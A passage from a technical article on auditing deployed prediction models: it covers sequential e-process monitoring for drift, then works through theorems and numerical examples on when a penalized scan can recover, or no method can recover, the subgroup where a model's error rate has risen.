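| New scanner, plus 500 other images | 17% | Yes | No | 1 |
| New scanner, patients over 80 only (50 images) | 27% | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| New scanner, all 500 images | 27% | Yes | Yes | 0 |

If chiseling uses its full 5% error allowance on a first test of all 10,000 images, it reports the whole set about 60% of the time, which is correct but doesn't help find the scanner. A higher cutoff would help, as would reserving the tests for smaller regions. A guarantee for every point has the opposite weakness, because the method can satisfy it by leaving out most of the affected cases.

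Both guarantees also concern current performance only, so a group that was always difficult can qualify.

### Testing again every week

Monitoring teams usually test a deployed model repeatedly, and each test can raise a false alarm. With independent weekly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, examined the common practice of repeating such a test after every new observation and found false alarms in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed.

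A simple correction is to divide the 5% among the 52 weeks, which leaves about 0.1% for each scan. A bootstrap then needs at least 1,039 simulated searches to produce a p-value that small. The correction also treats each week separately, so a modest failure may never pass the 0.1% threshold in any week.

An *e-process* accumulates the evidence instead. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets that the model has got worse. If it hasn't, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A team can therefore check the wealth after every case and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

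For a model with an old error rate of 7%, one possible bet multiplies the wealth by 3.79 after an error and by 0.79 after a correct prediction, so the average multiplier is 1 if the error rate hasn't changed. At the new scanner's error rate of 27%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 16 of its images.

To watch 100 separate groups with the same overall guarantee, the team can raise the threshold for each to 2,000. The alarm then sounds after about 40 images from the new scanner, or about 800 images in all, since the scanner produces 5% of them. If the team watches only the overall error rate, which rises from 7% to 8%, even the best fixed bet needs about 4,100 images.

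Li found the same advantage in a simulation where the quality of a language model's answers declined and another language model judged them. When the decline was mild and affected only one topic, a monitor with a separate e-process for each topic detected it, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did at any of three sampling rates.

The judge can also change, so Li has it repeatedly score a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. Any change in those scores must come from the judge. This check detected a silent update of the judge in all 60 runs.

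*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses a similar method for lending. It monitors whether a credit model still separates safe loans from risky ones, and it treats each month's number of defaults as fixed so that a general rise in defaults doesn't set off an alarm.

When many monitors run at once, Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the false discovery rate continuously. They still consider detecting gradual decline within subgroups an open problem.

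Ali and colleagues regard sequential tests as less relevant to deployed models, because the tests don't address how to find the group responsible for a failure. Li's monitor avoids this problem only by fixing the groups in advance. The list of groups could be longer, since the delay grows only with the logarithm of its length. With 335,000 fixed regions, the alarm in the scanner example would take about 84 of the new scanner's images instead of 40. But the team would have to know the old error rate in each region.

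## When the scan recovers the region

The tests in the previous section control false alarms, but they don't limit how far the reported region can be from the true one. Ali and colleagues prove such a limit for the penalized scan in Theorem 1. They assume the Gaussian model described earlier, with k of the n test cases (at most half) in the affected region R*. They also assume that R* belongs to the region family and that the search finds the region with the highest penalized score.

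### The theorem

The limit depends on the *effective dimension*,

$$D = \frac{d\sigma^2}{\mu^2},$$

which is the VC dimension of the region family divided by the squared signal-to-noise ratio. D is measured in cases. An affected region of D cases has an expected score of μ√D = σ√d, and with C = 1 that is no more than the smallest penalty the scan ever subtracts. A region has to be much larger than D before the scan can find it.

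The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the recovery error satisfies

$$\frac{|\hat R \,\triangle\, R^*|}{k} \le C\,\frac{D}{k}\left[\log\frac{n}{D} + \frac{1}{d}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right].$$

C is the unspecified constant from the penalty.

Multiplying both sides by k gives a limit on the number of misassigned cases:

$$C\left[D\log\frac{n}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right].$$

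The number of cases a scan may misplace does not depend on the size of the affected region. It may be the same for a region of 500 cases as for one of 5,000, so large regions are easier to recover only in the sense that the misplaced cases are a smaller share of the region.

Suppose there are 10,000 test cases, the region family has d = 3 (as circles on a map do), μ/σ is 0.5, and C is 1. Then D = 3/0.25 = 12, and the first term is 12 × log(10,000/12), or about 81 cases. That is 16% of a region of 500 cases, but 161% of a region of 50. A method that reported no cases would have an error of 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for the smaller region.

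The second term is the price of confidence. It adds 12 cases for a 95% guarantee and 18 for a 99% guarantee.

The next table changes one quantity at a time, leaving out the second term.

| Change to the example | D | Limit on misassigned cases | As a share of a region of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 81 | 16% |
| μ/σ doubles to 1 | 3 | 24 | 5% |
| μ/σ halves to 0.25 | 48 | 256 | 51% |
| d doubles to 6 | 24 | 145 | 29% |
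| n rises to 100,000, still with 500 affected | 12 | 108 | 22% |

The signal-to-noise ratio matters most because it is squared. Doubling the richness of the region family requires a little less than twice as many cases. Adding 90,000 unaffected cases does only modest harm because n appears inside a logarithm. All these figures depend on C, so they are better for comparing audits than for predicting any one audit's error.

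### Almost exact, but not exact

If the model fails for 5% of all cases and the test set grows, the limit changes as follows.

| Test cases | Affected cases | Limit on misassigned cases | Recovery error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 81 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 108 | 2.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 136 | 0.27% |

The recovery error tends to zero, so the theorem guarantees almost exact recovery. (The probability δ can tend to zero too, as long as it does so slowly.) But the theorem does not guarantee exact recovery, because the permitted number of misassigned cases rises. Guaranteeing exact recovery would require that number to fall below one, which takes a signal-to-noise ratio of nearly 6 with 10,000 test cases and d = 3.

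For intervals, the lack of an exact guarantee reflects a limit on every method. Each end of an affected age interval is a *change-point*, a place in a sequence where the mean jumps. *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization* (Verzelen, Fromont and colleagues, 2020) proves that no method can locate a jump of size μ with an average error much smaller than σ²/μ² cases. More data elsewhere in the sequence don't help, because only the cases close to the jump contain information about its exact position.

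They also show that good methods achieve an error of this order once the jump is large enough to detect. In a standard large-sample approximation, the best-fitting boundary is off by 3σ²/μ² cases on average. At a ratio of 0.5, that means 12 cases at each end, or 24 in all, for any n. The limit in Theorem 1 for intervals (d = 2, C = 1) grows with n, from 57 cases at n = 10,000 to 75 at n = 100,000. The logarithm is therefore unnecessary for intervals. Theorem 1 includes the logarithm because the theorem covers every family of dimension d, and for some families no method can avoid it, as the next section explains.

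Exact recovery is much easier when no wrong region is close to the right one. Liu and Arias-Castro study blocks made from any rows and any columns of a data table, where the nearest wrong block differs from the true one by an entire row or column. If the true block is 100 by 100, that difference is at least 100 cells, which together provide far more evidence than one case at the end of an interval.

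Suppose this block is hidden in a table of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, with σ = 1. For a scan that is given the block's size, the large-sample thresholds that Liu and Arias-Castro cite are a rise of 0.48 for almost exact recovery and 0.73 for exact recovery. They prove that their own penalized scan, which isn't given the size, recovers the block exactly at a rise of 2.1, and they suspect that a much smaller rise would be enough. For an interval with a rise of 0.73, the scan's estimate would still be off by five or six cases at each end.

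One part of a region can also be much harder to recover than the rest. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* gives the example of a "kite", a group of densely connected nodes in a network, with a thin tail attached to the group. Exact recovery of the kite is impossible because the tail has too few connections to stand out. A method that finds the dense group and misses the tail can still have a small recovery error.

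### Comparing the winner with the true region

The proof starts from the fact that the reported region R̂ has the highest penalized score, so its score must be at least as high as that of R*.

Write L for the *overlap loss*, one minus the overlap fraction introduced with the scan statistic:

$$L = 1 - \frac{|\hat R \cap R^*|}{\sqrt{|\hat R|\,|R^*|}}.$$

L is 0 if the two regions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. Also write ξ(R) for the noise in a region's score, scaled to be standard normal, and p(R) for its penalty, both in units of σ. The score of R̂ is then μ√k(1 − L) + σξ(R̂), and the score of R* is μ√k + σξ(R*). Since R̂ has the higher score after penalties,

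$$L \le \frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt k}\Big[\xi(\hat R) - \xi(R^*) + p(R^*) - p(\hat R)\Big].$$

A wrong region loses signal in proportion to its overlap loss, L, so the scan selects it only if more favorable noise or a smaller penalty makes up the difference. If the affected region in the example has 2,000 cases, its expected score is 0.5 × √2,000 = 22.4. For a region with an overlap loss of 0.25, the difference is then 5.6 points.

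The rest of the proof limits how much luck can contribute. Noise is hardest to control across the whole family, which contains many very different regions, and much easier to control among regions close to R*. Ali and colleagues therefore first show that R̂ must be fairly close to R*, then use that to get a much better bound.

*Fast localization of anomalous patches in spatial data under dependence* (2026) also works in two stages. It first bounds the number of misassigned cases at order √n divided by the size of the jump, which would be about 200 for 10,000 cases and a jump of 0.5. It then starts a finer analysis from that bound.

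### Ruling out distant regions

The first stage relies mainly on the penalty. With a large enough C, the penalty exceeds the noise for every region at once, apart from an allowance for δ.

Ali and colleagues cover all sizes together by grouping regions of similar size and giving each group a share of the failure probability δ. They can then use the *union bound*, the rule that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances.

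The winner's penalty now cancels its luck, which leaves

$$L \le \frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt k}\left[p(R^*) + C\sqrt{\log\frac{1}{\delta}}\right].$$

The right side contains only the true region's penalty and the allowance for δ. The proof requires the right side to be at most 1/8. In the example with 2,000 affected cases and C = 1, the true region's penalty is 2.80, so the right side is 2.80/22.4, or almost exactly 1/8, before the allowance for δ.

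Once L is this small, the recovery error is at most 3L, so bounding the overlap loss also bounds the share of misassigned cases. Ali and colleagues state this factor of three for every L up to 1/2, but it holds only up to about 0.23. For example, a region that contains R* and is four times as large has L = 1/2 but a recovery error of 3. This mistake doesn't affect their result, because the proof uses the factor only for L up to 1/6.

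### Narrowing down the nearby regions

A region R close to R* shares most of its cases with R*, so most of the noise in their scores is the same and cancels when the scores are compared. The remaining noise, ξ(R) − ξ(R*), is normal with mean 0 and variance 2L. Its standard deviation is 0.5 when the overlap loss L is 1/8, and 0.1 when L is 1/200.

The scan can select any of the nearby regions, so the proof has to bound the largest of these differences. It uses *covering numbers*, which count substantially different regions and also determine the form of the penalty.

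For example, 10,000 cases sorted by age have about 50 million intervals. If endpoints are restricted to multiples of 100, every interval is within 50 cases of an allowed one at each end, so about 5,000 allowed intervals approximate all 50 million to within 100 cases. Approximating them to within 10 cases takes about 500,000 intervals. The number grows like (n/t)², and Haussler's bound extends this pattern to any family, with d as the exponent. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) gives a short, purely statistical proof of Haussler's result.

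Two standard results turn these counts into a limit on the noise:

- *Dudley's entropy integral* bounds the average of the largest difference. It approximates each region by a sequence of closer and closer stand-ins, and adds up how much luck is available at each refinement.
- *Gaussian concentration* shows that the largest difference rarely strays far above its average. For regions with overlap loss up to L, the chance of exceeding the average by more than 2√(Lt) is at most e⁻ᵗ.

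Together they imply that, among regions with overlap loss up to L, the largest noise difference is about

$$\sqrt{d\,L\,\log\frac{n}{kL}},$$

up to a constant and the allowance for δ.

The final part of the argument, called *peeling*, sorts the nearby regions into shells by overlap loss. One shell covers losses between 1/16 and 1/8, the next covers losses between 1/32 and 1/16, and so on inwards. Each shell inward halves the signal that a wrong region loses, but reduces what it could gain by luck only by a factor of about √2. The lost signal is larger than any likely gain from luck far from R*, but smaller close to R*. The table shows this for the region of 2,000 cases, in units of σ and with the unknown constants set to 1.

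| Overlap loss | Signal lost | Largest likely noise difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2.80 | 1.18 |
| 1/16 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 1/32 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 1/64 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The two are about equal when the overlap loss is 1/32. The scan is therefore unlikely to report a region with a much larger loss, but it can easily report one with a loss of 1/64 by chance.

Setting the lost signal equal to the noise gives the general answer. From μ√k L/σ = √(dL log(n/(kL))) it follows that

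$$L = \frac{D}{k}\log\frac{n}{kL}.$$

The logarithm is at least about 1 in the cases of interest, so kL is at least about D. Replacing kL by D inside the logarithm can therefore only raise the right side, which becomes (D/k) log(n/D), the first term of the theorem. The second term comes from the allowance for δ in the same way.

Penalties also differ between nearby regions, but only slightly, because the regions are similar in size. The difference is at most a constant times √d · L, which is about √(D/k) times the lost signal, μ√k L/σ. It is therefore negligible in the proof when D is a small enough fraction of k.

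### A missing logarithm in the stated condition

Theorem 1 as stated requires only that D be at most of order k. This is enough for the comparison of penalties just described, but not for ruling out distant regions. That stage needs the true region's expected score to be several times its penalty, which means

$$k \ge \text{constant} \times D\,\log\frac{en}{k}.$$

The logarithm matters even when D is less than k. Suppose the family is all age intervals, n = 10,000, μ/σ = 0.5 and C = 1, and the model fails on an interval of only 10 cases, so that k = 10 and D = 8. The true interval has an expected score of 1.58 and a penalty of 3.98, for an expected total of −2.40. The full test set has a higher expected total, −1.36. If the scan reported the full test set, the recovery error would be 999, compared with the theorem's bound of 5.7.

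A larger C doesn't make the statement true, because it raises the penalty for small regions more than the penalty for the full set. For any fixed constants, the full set scores higher than the true region once n/k is large enough.

The missing logarithm looks like a slip in the theorem's statement, not a flaw in the result. When Ali and colleagues discuss the theorem, they say it assumes a signal-to-noise ratio of at least √(d log(n/k)/k), up to a constant.

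In the example with d = 3 and D = 12, the stated condition allows regions of 12 or more cases if the constant is 1. Including the logarithm raises the minimum to about 71, so the region of 50 cases satisfies the stated condition but not the corrected one. An auditor who uses the theorem only when its bound is well below 1 mostly avoids this problem, because D log(n/D) must then be well below k, and so the corrected condition also holds, up to constants.

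The constants in the proof are far less favourable than 1. The proof requires an expected score of at least eight times the penalty to rule out distant regions. In the same example, only regions of about 2,000 or more cases reach that score, even with C = 1. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the error changes with d, n and μ/σ than for estimating the smallest region a scan can find.

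### A sharper threshold for intervals

The bound in Theorem 1 tends to zero only if μ√k/σ grows faster than √(d log(n/k)). If that ratio stays at ten times √(d log(n/k)), the bound approaches a nonzero constant, so the theorem doesn't establish almost exact recovery.

Kou proves a sharper result for intervals that are short relative to the whole sequence. With σ = 1, the penalized scan achieves almost exact recovery when μ√k exceeds √(2 log(en/k)) by an amount that tends to infinity, however slowly. The ratio of μ√k to this threshold can therefore approach 1, and the threshold has no unknown constant.

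But Kou's theorem gives only a weak guarantee of the reported interval's accuracy. It uses the same overlap loss, and shows only that the loss will be below any limit that shrinks more slowly than √(log log n / log n). That expression is 0.49 for 10,000 cases and still 0.38 for a billion. If the interval contains a million of those billion cases, with μ/σ = 0.5 and C = 1, Theorem 1 allows about 149 misassigned cases, or 0.015% of the interval. Kou's theorem is therefore the better guide to the weakest signal at which a scan can find an interval, while Theorem 1 is the better guide to how accurate the scan becomes when the signal is stronger.

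## When no method can recover the region

When only 50 of the 10,000 cases in the previous section's example are affected and μ/σ is 0.5, Theorem 1 gives no useful guarantee for the scan. A better method might still find the region, but Theorem 2 of Ali and colleagues limits the possible improvement. In the hardest region families, every method misassigns about as many cases as the scan does.

### What Theorem 2 states

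The theorem uses the same Gaussian model. It takes n test cases, an affected region of k cases (at most half of n) and a number d no larger than k. For these numbers there is a family of regions, each with k cases and together with VC dimension at most 2d, that defeats every method in the following sense. If chance picks the affected region from the family, with all regions equally likely, any method misassigns at least T cases with probability at least 1/4. Here T is the largest whole number t, up to k, for which

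$$t\,\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2} \le c\,\min(d,t)\,\log\frac{n-k+t}{t}.$$

The left side measures the evidence that t cases provide. The right side is roughly an unspecified constant c times the logarithm of the number of ways the family can arrange those t cases. When the left side is smaller, the data aren't enough to identify the true arrangement. The theorem applies as long as μ²/σ² is at most c log(n − k + 1), which ensures that T is at least 1.

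"Any method" includes methods with unlimited computing time that are given μ, σ, k and the family. It excludes methods given other information, such as a maintenance log showing which scanner the hospital replaced.

The theorem is about the hardest family of a given dimension, and a short list of fixed groups can be much easier. Suppose 10,000 patients are in 20 wards of 500, the model fails in one ward, and μ/σ is 0.25. The failing ward has an expected score of 5.6, and choosing the ward with the highest score finds it more than 99.9% of the time. If the model instead fails for 500 patients who are consecutive in age, the large-sample formula from the previous section gives a total error of 96 cases across the two ends of the interval.

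### Many regions, too little evidence

The proof needs many regions that differ substantially from each other but produce similar data. Suppose three hospitals each have 20 wards of about 167 patients, and the model fails in one ward at each hospital. That gives 20³ = 8,000 possible regions of 500 patients, in a family of VC dimension 3. Any two of these regions differ by at least 333 patients, because choosing the wrong ward at even one hospital leaves out about 167 affected patients and includes about 167 others.

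The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how easily data can distinguish two regions. It is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true region over the other. In the Gaussian model, each case that belongs to only one of the two regions adds μ²/(2σ²). In the example, any two regions differ in at most 1,000 patients, so the divergence is at most 500μ²/σ².

*Fano's inequality* turns this similarity into a chance of error. If M regions are equally likely and the divergence between any two is at most B, every method names the wrong region with probability at least

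$$1 - \frac{B + \log 2}{\log M}.$$

At μ/σ = 0.1, B is 5 and log M is 8.99, so every method fails to identify the true region at least 37% of the time. A report with fewer than 167 misassigned patients would be closer to the true region than to any other, and so would identify it. Every method must therefore misassign at least 167 patients at least 37% of the time.

Fano's inequality is conservative, and at a ratio of 0.134 it gives no useful bound for this example. Yet even the best way to guess the region, choosing the highest-scoring ward at each hospital, finds all three wards only about 10% of the time. It misassigns 540 patients on average, slightly more than reporting no patients would.

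Ali and colleagues generalize this construction to d blocks of cases, each containing a run of k/d consecutive affected cases. When there are many blocks, two regions that differ in only one block are too similar for the proof. They therefore draw regions at random to show that a large collection exists in which any two differ by more than k/2 cases.

For stronger signals, the proof needs a different family of regions. At μ/σ = 0.5, a ward of 167 patients has an expected score of 6.5 and is easy to find, so the proof gives all regions the same k − t cases and hides only the other t. In the example, 440 affected patients could be known in advance, with the other 60 in three wards of 20, one in each hospital. Each hospital has about 159 wards of this size, and the highest-scoring one is the right one only 35% of the time. Choosing it in each hospital misassigns 78 patients on average, close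 to the scan's upper bound of 81 in Theorem 1 when C is 1.

The published proof has two minor flaws. First, it actually supports an error of T/4, which matters little because c is unspecified. Second, when t is more than about a seventeenth of the cases under consideration, the proof switches to regions that differ by at most 2d cases, which is often far fewer than it needs. Moving whole runs of cases, as in the ward example, fixes this second flaw.

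### Swapping two cases

A simpler argument works at any signal strength. Suppose the auditor knows k − d of the affected patients. The other d are hidden in d pairs, each with exactly one affected patient.

The best method picks the patient with the higher score in each pair. It picks the wrong one with probability Φ(−μ/(σ√2)), and each wrong pick misassigns two cases. Every method therefore misassigns at least

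$$2d\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma\sqrt 2}\right)$$

cases on average. With d = 3, this is 1.4 cases at μ/σ = 1 and 0.1 at μ/σ = 3.

Ali and colleagues state the weaker bound (d/4) exp(−μ²/2σ²), which is 0.45 and 0.008 for the same two ratios. Their derivation gives only exp(−μ²/σ²), because a swap changes two cases rather than one, but the exact calculation confirms the bound they state.

### From hopeless to easy

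Together, the two arguments divide signal strengths into ranges. The table omits constants, and its example uses n = 10,000, k = 500 and d = 3.

| μ²/σ² | μ/σ in the example | Cases that every method misassigns | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below d log(n/k)/k | below 0.13 | About k, as many as the region contains | 500 |
| From there to log(n/d) | 0.13 to 2.8 | About D log(n/D) | Falls from 500 to 3 |
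| From there to log n | 2.8 to 3.0 | About n exp(−μ²/σ²) | Falls from 3 to 1 |
| Above log n | above 3.0 | At least (d/4) exp(−μ²/2σ²) on average | Less than 0.01 |
| Far above log n | above about 8 | Almost none, even without using regions | Almost none |

The first threshold matters most for an audit. For a region of 50 cases, it rises from 0.13 to 0.56. A region of that size with μ/σ = 0.5 is below 0.56, so a better algorithm can't recover it if the family is one of the hardest. The threshold also matches the corrected condition for Theorem 1, so the scan starts to work at about the signal strength where recovery becomes possible.

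These figures depend on setting c to 1. The published proof supports a c of at most 1/64, which would divide the first threshold by at least eight. Judging by the three hospitals, the real threshold seems much closer to 0.13 than to an eighth of that.

In the middle range, D is again the effective dimension, dσ²/μ². With c = 1, T is 188 cases at μ/σ = 0.25, 60 at 0.5 and 18 at 1. The corresponding limits from Theorem 1, with C = 1, are 256, 81 and 24. The penalized scan, which isn't given μ or k, therefore loses at most a constant factor compared with the best method that is given them, at least in the hardest families.

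Near log n, the regions in the hard family share a large known core and differ in a single case. Suppose the auditor knows 499 of the affected patients, and the last one could be any of the other 9,501. At μ/σ = 3, the last affected patient's score averages 3, but the highest of the 9,500 unaffected scores averages 3.84. The highest-scoring of the 9,501 patients is the affected one only about one time in five.

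### How much a region family helps

Without any restriction on the region's shape, the affected cases could be any k of the n. This family has VC dimension k, so substituting k for d in the first threshold gives a required μ²/σ² of log(n/k). For a family of dimension d, the required μ²/σ² is smaller by a factor of k/d. With d = 3 and k = 500, that factor is about 167, which reduces the required μ/σ by a factor of about 13.

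*Variable selection with Hamming loss* gives precise results for the unrestricted problem. The best rule that judges each case by its own score flags a case when

$$Z_i \ge \frac{\mu}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}\log\left(\frac nk - 1\right).$$

Methods that use all the scores together can do only slightly better. The next table compares this rule's expected recovery error with the limit from Theorem 1 (C = 1) for a family of dimension 3, again with 500 of 10,000 cases affected.

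| μ/σ | Any 500 cases | Region family with d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 16% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 5% |
| 2 | 81% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 16% | 0.4% |

At a ratio of 1, the rule flags only cases with scores above 3.44, so it misses more than 99% of the affected ones. A lower cutoff would flag too many of the 9,500 unaffected cases.

As n grows, almost exact recovery of an arbitrary set becomes possible when μ/σ passes √(2 log((n − k)/k)). Exact recovery becomes possible at

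$$\sqrt{2\log(n-k)} + \sqrt{2\log k}.$$

In the example, these thresholds are 2.4 and 7.8. The first is a poor guide at this sample size, because even the best rule has an expected recovery error of 64% at 2.4.

*Identification of Signal, Noise, and Indistinguishable Subsets in High-Dimensional Data Analysis* (Jeng, 2013) simulates what happens between the two thresholds, using 10,000 cases, of which 200 have a raised mean, and ranking them from most to least extreme. When the mean was raised by 3 standard deviations, the top 65 cases were all real signals, but the last signal was in position 3,090. With a rise of 4, these figures were 116 and 928. The 200 signals filled the top 200 positions only when the rise reached 7.5, which is also the threshold that the formula for exact recovery gives for these numbers. Jeng suggests sorting cases into signals, noise and an indistinguishable group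 for which researchers could collect more data.

### Why exact recovery fails at the edge

The pairs of patients also show why exact recovery can be impossible however large the region is. With μ/σ = 1 and three pairs, the best method gets all three right only 44% of the time, whether 497 or 49,997 other affected patients are known in advance. Almost exact recovery still succeeds, because the expected number of misassigned cases stays at 1.4 as the region grows. The recovery error therefore falls from 0.3% for a region of 500 cases to 0.003% for one of 50,000.

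An age interval has the same problem at each end, however many affected patients are in the middle. For exact recovery, μ/σ itself has to grow with the number of cases, n. In the family with one stray case, it has to reach about √(2 log n), which is 4.3 for 10,000 cases.

Exact recovery can succeed at a fixed μ/σ if every possible mistake involves many cases, as with the blocks in the previous section. Dadon and colleagues study blocks of consecutive rows and columns, which also meet this condition, since shifting a 100-by-100 block by one row changes 200 cells. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method can recover a fixed share of such a block once the rise is about 0.01 standard deviations, and the whole block exactly once it is about 0.1. The rise needed for exact recovery falls as the block grows.

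A real audit is more like the age interval than the table. Patients rarely form such a grid because their ages and blood pressures are mostly distinct, so moving one side of a box usually adds or removes one patient at a time.

*Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* studies a hidden pattern in a random network, a group of connections that appear more often than the others. It divides the pattern into layers by peeling off the densest part first, then the next densest, and so on. The last layer is the weakest and sets the threshold for exact recovery. Exact recovery is possible only if the number of connections per node in that layer exceeds a constant times log n, divided by the divergence between a normal connection and one in the pattern. Theorem 2 also compares evidence with the logarithm of a number of alternatives.

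### Is recovery harder than detection?

Detecting a single short interval is no easier than recovering it almost exactly. The penalized scan in the previous section recovers such an interval almost exactly once μ√k/σ exceeds √(2 log(en/k)) by a growing margin. Kou points out that without that margin, no test can reliably detect the interval. With 10,000 cases, the threshold for μ/σ is 1.26 for an interval of 10 cases and 0.33 for one of 100.

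The same result holds for upright rectangles on a map, where n is the total number of cells. A rectangle of 100 cells on a 100-by-100 map therefore also has a boundary of 0.33, even though rectangles have VC dimension 4 and intervals have VC dimension 2. VC dimension limits how hard a family can be, but families with different VC dimensions can be equally hard.

Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010), in *On Combinatorial Testing Problems*, give bounds for detection in any family of equally large regions. They add a test's false-alarm rate to its average miss rate, so a test that ignores the data has a total error of 1. Whatever the family, the total error is at least 1/2 if

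$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma} \le \sqrt{\frac{4}{k}\log\frac43},$$

which is 0.048 for 500 cases. The limit is higher for symmetric families, in which every case is equally likely to be affected and every region overlaps with the others in the same way. For these families, the total error is at least 1/2 up to

$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac1k\log\left(1+\frac nk\right)}.$$

The three hospitals with 20 wards each form such a family, and the detection limit there is 0.078. Recovering the wards still failed at 0.134, so detection and recovery become possible at broadly similar signal strengths. Conversely, Addario-Berry and colleagues show that a scan detects the region once μ/σ exceeds a constant times √(d log n/k), plus a smaller term for confidence. Ali and colleagues compare these bounds with their own theorems and conclude that recovery may not be much harder than detection.

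This conclusion needs a qualification for rich families. A test that adds up all the scores has the same power whatever the family. With 500 of 10,000 cases affected, this test has a total error of 10% at μ/σ = 0.66. If the affected cases could be any 500, even the best method has a recovery error of practically 100% at that ratio.

Ali and colleagues point out that the gap can be even wider in sparse regression, where k of n unknown coefficients are nonzero and each of n measurements is a noisy weighted sum of all the coefficients. Finding the nonzero coefficients requires a μ²/σ² of order log n when k is a small share of n, but detection can succeed once kμ/σ is large. If all the nonzero coefficients are positive, the researcher can measure the same equally weighted sum n times and average the results. With n = 10,000 and k = 500, this detects coefficients of 0.007 standard deviations with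 a total error of about 10%, but it gives no information about which coefficients are nonzero.

A hidden block made from any rows and any columns of a table shows both patterns. If the block is small, detection and recovery are about equally hard. Goswami and Mukherjee (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Risks and Phase Transitions in Sparse Submatrix Detection*, start from the known detection boundary for a k-by-k block in an N-by-N table of noise with standard deviation 1. The boundary is a rise of

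$$\min\left\{\frac{N}{k^2},\ \sqrt{\frac{4\log(N/k)}{k}}\right\}.$$

For a 100-by-100 block in a table of 10,000 rows and columns, this is 0.43. That is close to the previous section's threshold of 0.48 for almost exact recovery by a scan that knows the block's size, and well below the threshold of 0.73 for exact recovery. Liu and Arias-Castro leave open whether a scan that isn't given the size can also reach the threshold for almost exact recovery.

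Goswami and Mukherjee also calculate how quickly detection improves as the rise crosses this boundary. When the rise is 10% below the boundary, adding up the whole table gives a total error of about 85%, and no test can widen that 15-point gap below 100% by more than a constant factor. When the rise is 10% above the boundary, their leading-order formula for the best test gives an error of about 0.004%.

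A large block is easier to detect than to recover because detection can use the sum over the whole table. For a 1,000-by-1,000 block in the same table, the thresholds of Dadon and colleagues are a rise of about 0.01 for detection and 0.03 for recovery, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten such blocks, the detection threshold falls to about 0.001 and the recovery threshold stays the same. Limits on computing time can widen the gap further. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) describes a range of signals in which detection is easy but no polynomial-time method of recovery is known.

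## What the limits demand of a real audit

The thresholds in the last two sections depend on μ/σ, which monitoring teams don't normally record. Many teams know only whether each prediction was right or wrong. If a wrong prediction scores 1 and a right one 0, the scores have mean e₀ and standard deviation √(e₀(1 − e₀)), where e₀ is the old error rate. When the error rate in a region rises to e₁, the signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about

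$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma} \approx \frac{e_1 - e_0}{\sqrt{e_0(1-e_0)}}.$$

For a rise from 10% to 20%, this is 0.1/0.3 = 0.333.

### How many affected cases an audit needs

For intervals of one feature, the boundary between possible and impossible recovery is μ√k/σ = √(2 log(en/k)). Solving for k gives

$$k = \frac{2\log(en/k)}{(\mu/\sigma)^2}.$$

With 10,000 test cases and an error rate that rises from 10% to 20%, the right side is 18 log(27,183/k), where k is the number of affected cases. At k = 100 it equals 18 × 5.6 = 101, so the boundary is at about 100 affected cases. If the error rate rises only to 15%, the factor of 18 becomes 72, and the boundary moves to about 320 cases.

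| Error rate before and now | μ/σ | Affected cases at the boundary | Extra errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 0.67 | 31 | 6 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.33 | 100 | 10 |
| 10% to 15% | 0.17 | 320 | 16 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.07 | 1,350 | 27 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.10 | 720 | 7 |

At the boundary, a rise from 10% to 20% adds only ten errors to the thousand or so that the model makes anyway.

These counts are approximate, and mostly too low. The formula uses the standard deviation from before the rise, 0.3, but at an error rate of 20% it is 0.4, so the affected region's score varies more than the theory assumes. A larger problem is that the boundary applies to very large samples. *Calibrating the scan statistic* measures by simulation how strong a signal has to be for an 80% chance of detection, with a 10% false-alarm rate and 10,000 normally distributed scores. For intervals of 100 to 500 cases,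 the penalized scan needs about twice the number of affected cases given by the boundary. Interpolating between the simulated lengths gives about 180 cases for the rise to 20% and 590 for the rise to 15%. The plain scan needs about 260 and 1,000, respectively.

The gap closes slowly, and even with a million test cases the penalized scan needs nearly twice the number the boundary requires for intervals of this length. The same paper proves that, for very short intervals, adding 100 to the plain scan's critical value would not change whether its power tends to 1. No one would use a test with that change, so optimality in this large-sample sense is little guide to a real audit. Walther adds that the large-sample results seem especially unreliable as a guide when a scan covers several features.

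Much the same limit applies to repair. In their simplified setting, Ali and colleagues compare correcting the reported region by its average error with leaving the model alone. Leaving it alone gives a total squared error of kμ². Correcting the region gives at most about σ²d log(n/D), taking the unknown constant as 1 and omitting the allowance for confidence. For 100 cases with μ/σ = 0.333 and d = 2, these are 11.1σ² and 12.6σ², so the bound doesn't guarantee that the repair helps. With 320 such cases, the error from leaving the model alone rises to 35.6σ², while the bound for the repair stays at 12.6σ².

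Narrow groups in real audits are often too small to test reliably. Adu Bonsu had 50,650 test patients and calculated which groups were large enough to show a meaningful difference between two models' discrimination. Among groups defined by one attribute, 75% were large enough, compared with 31.3% for two attributes and none for three. The pattern should be similar when testing for a rise in errors, because each added attribute shrinks the groups. Small groups also made the test produce more false positives than expected. In simulations with 25 patients per group and no true difference, the test found a difference 60.6% of the time, while the large-sample formula predicted 29.2%.

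### Why single errors say so little

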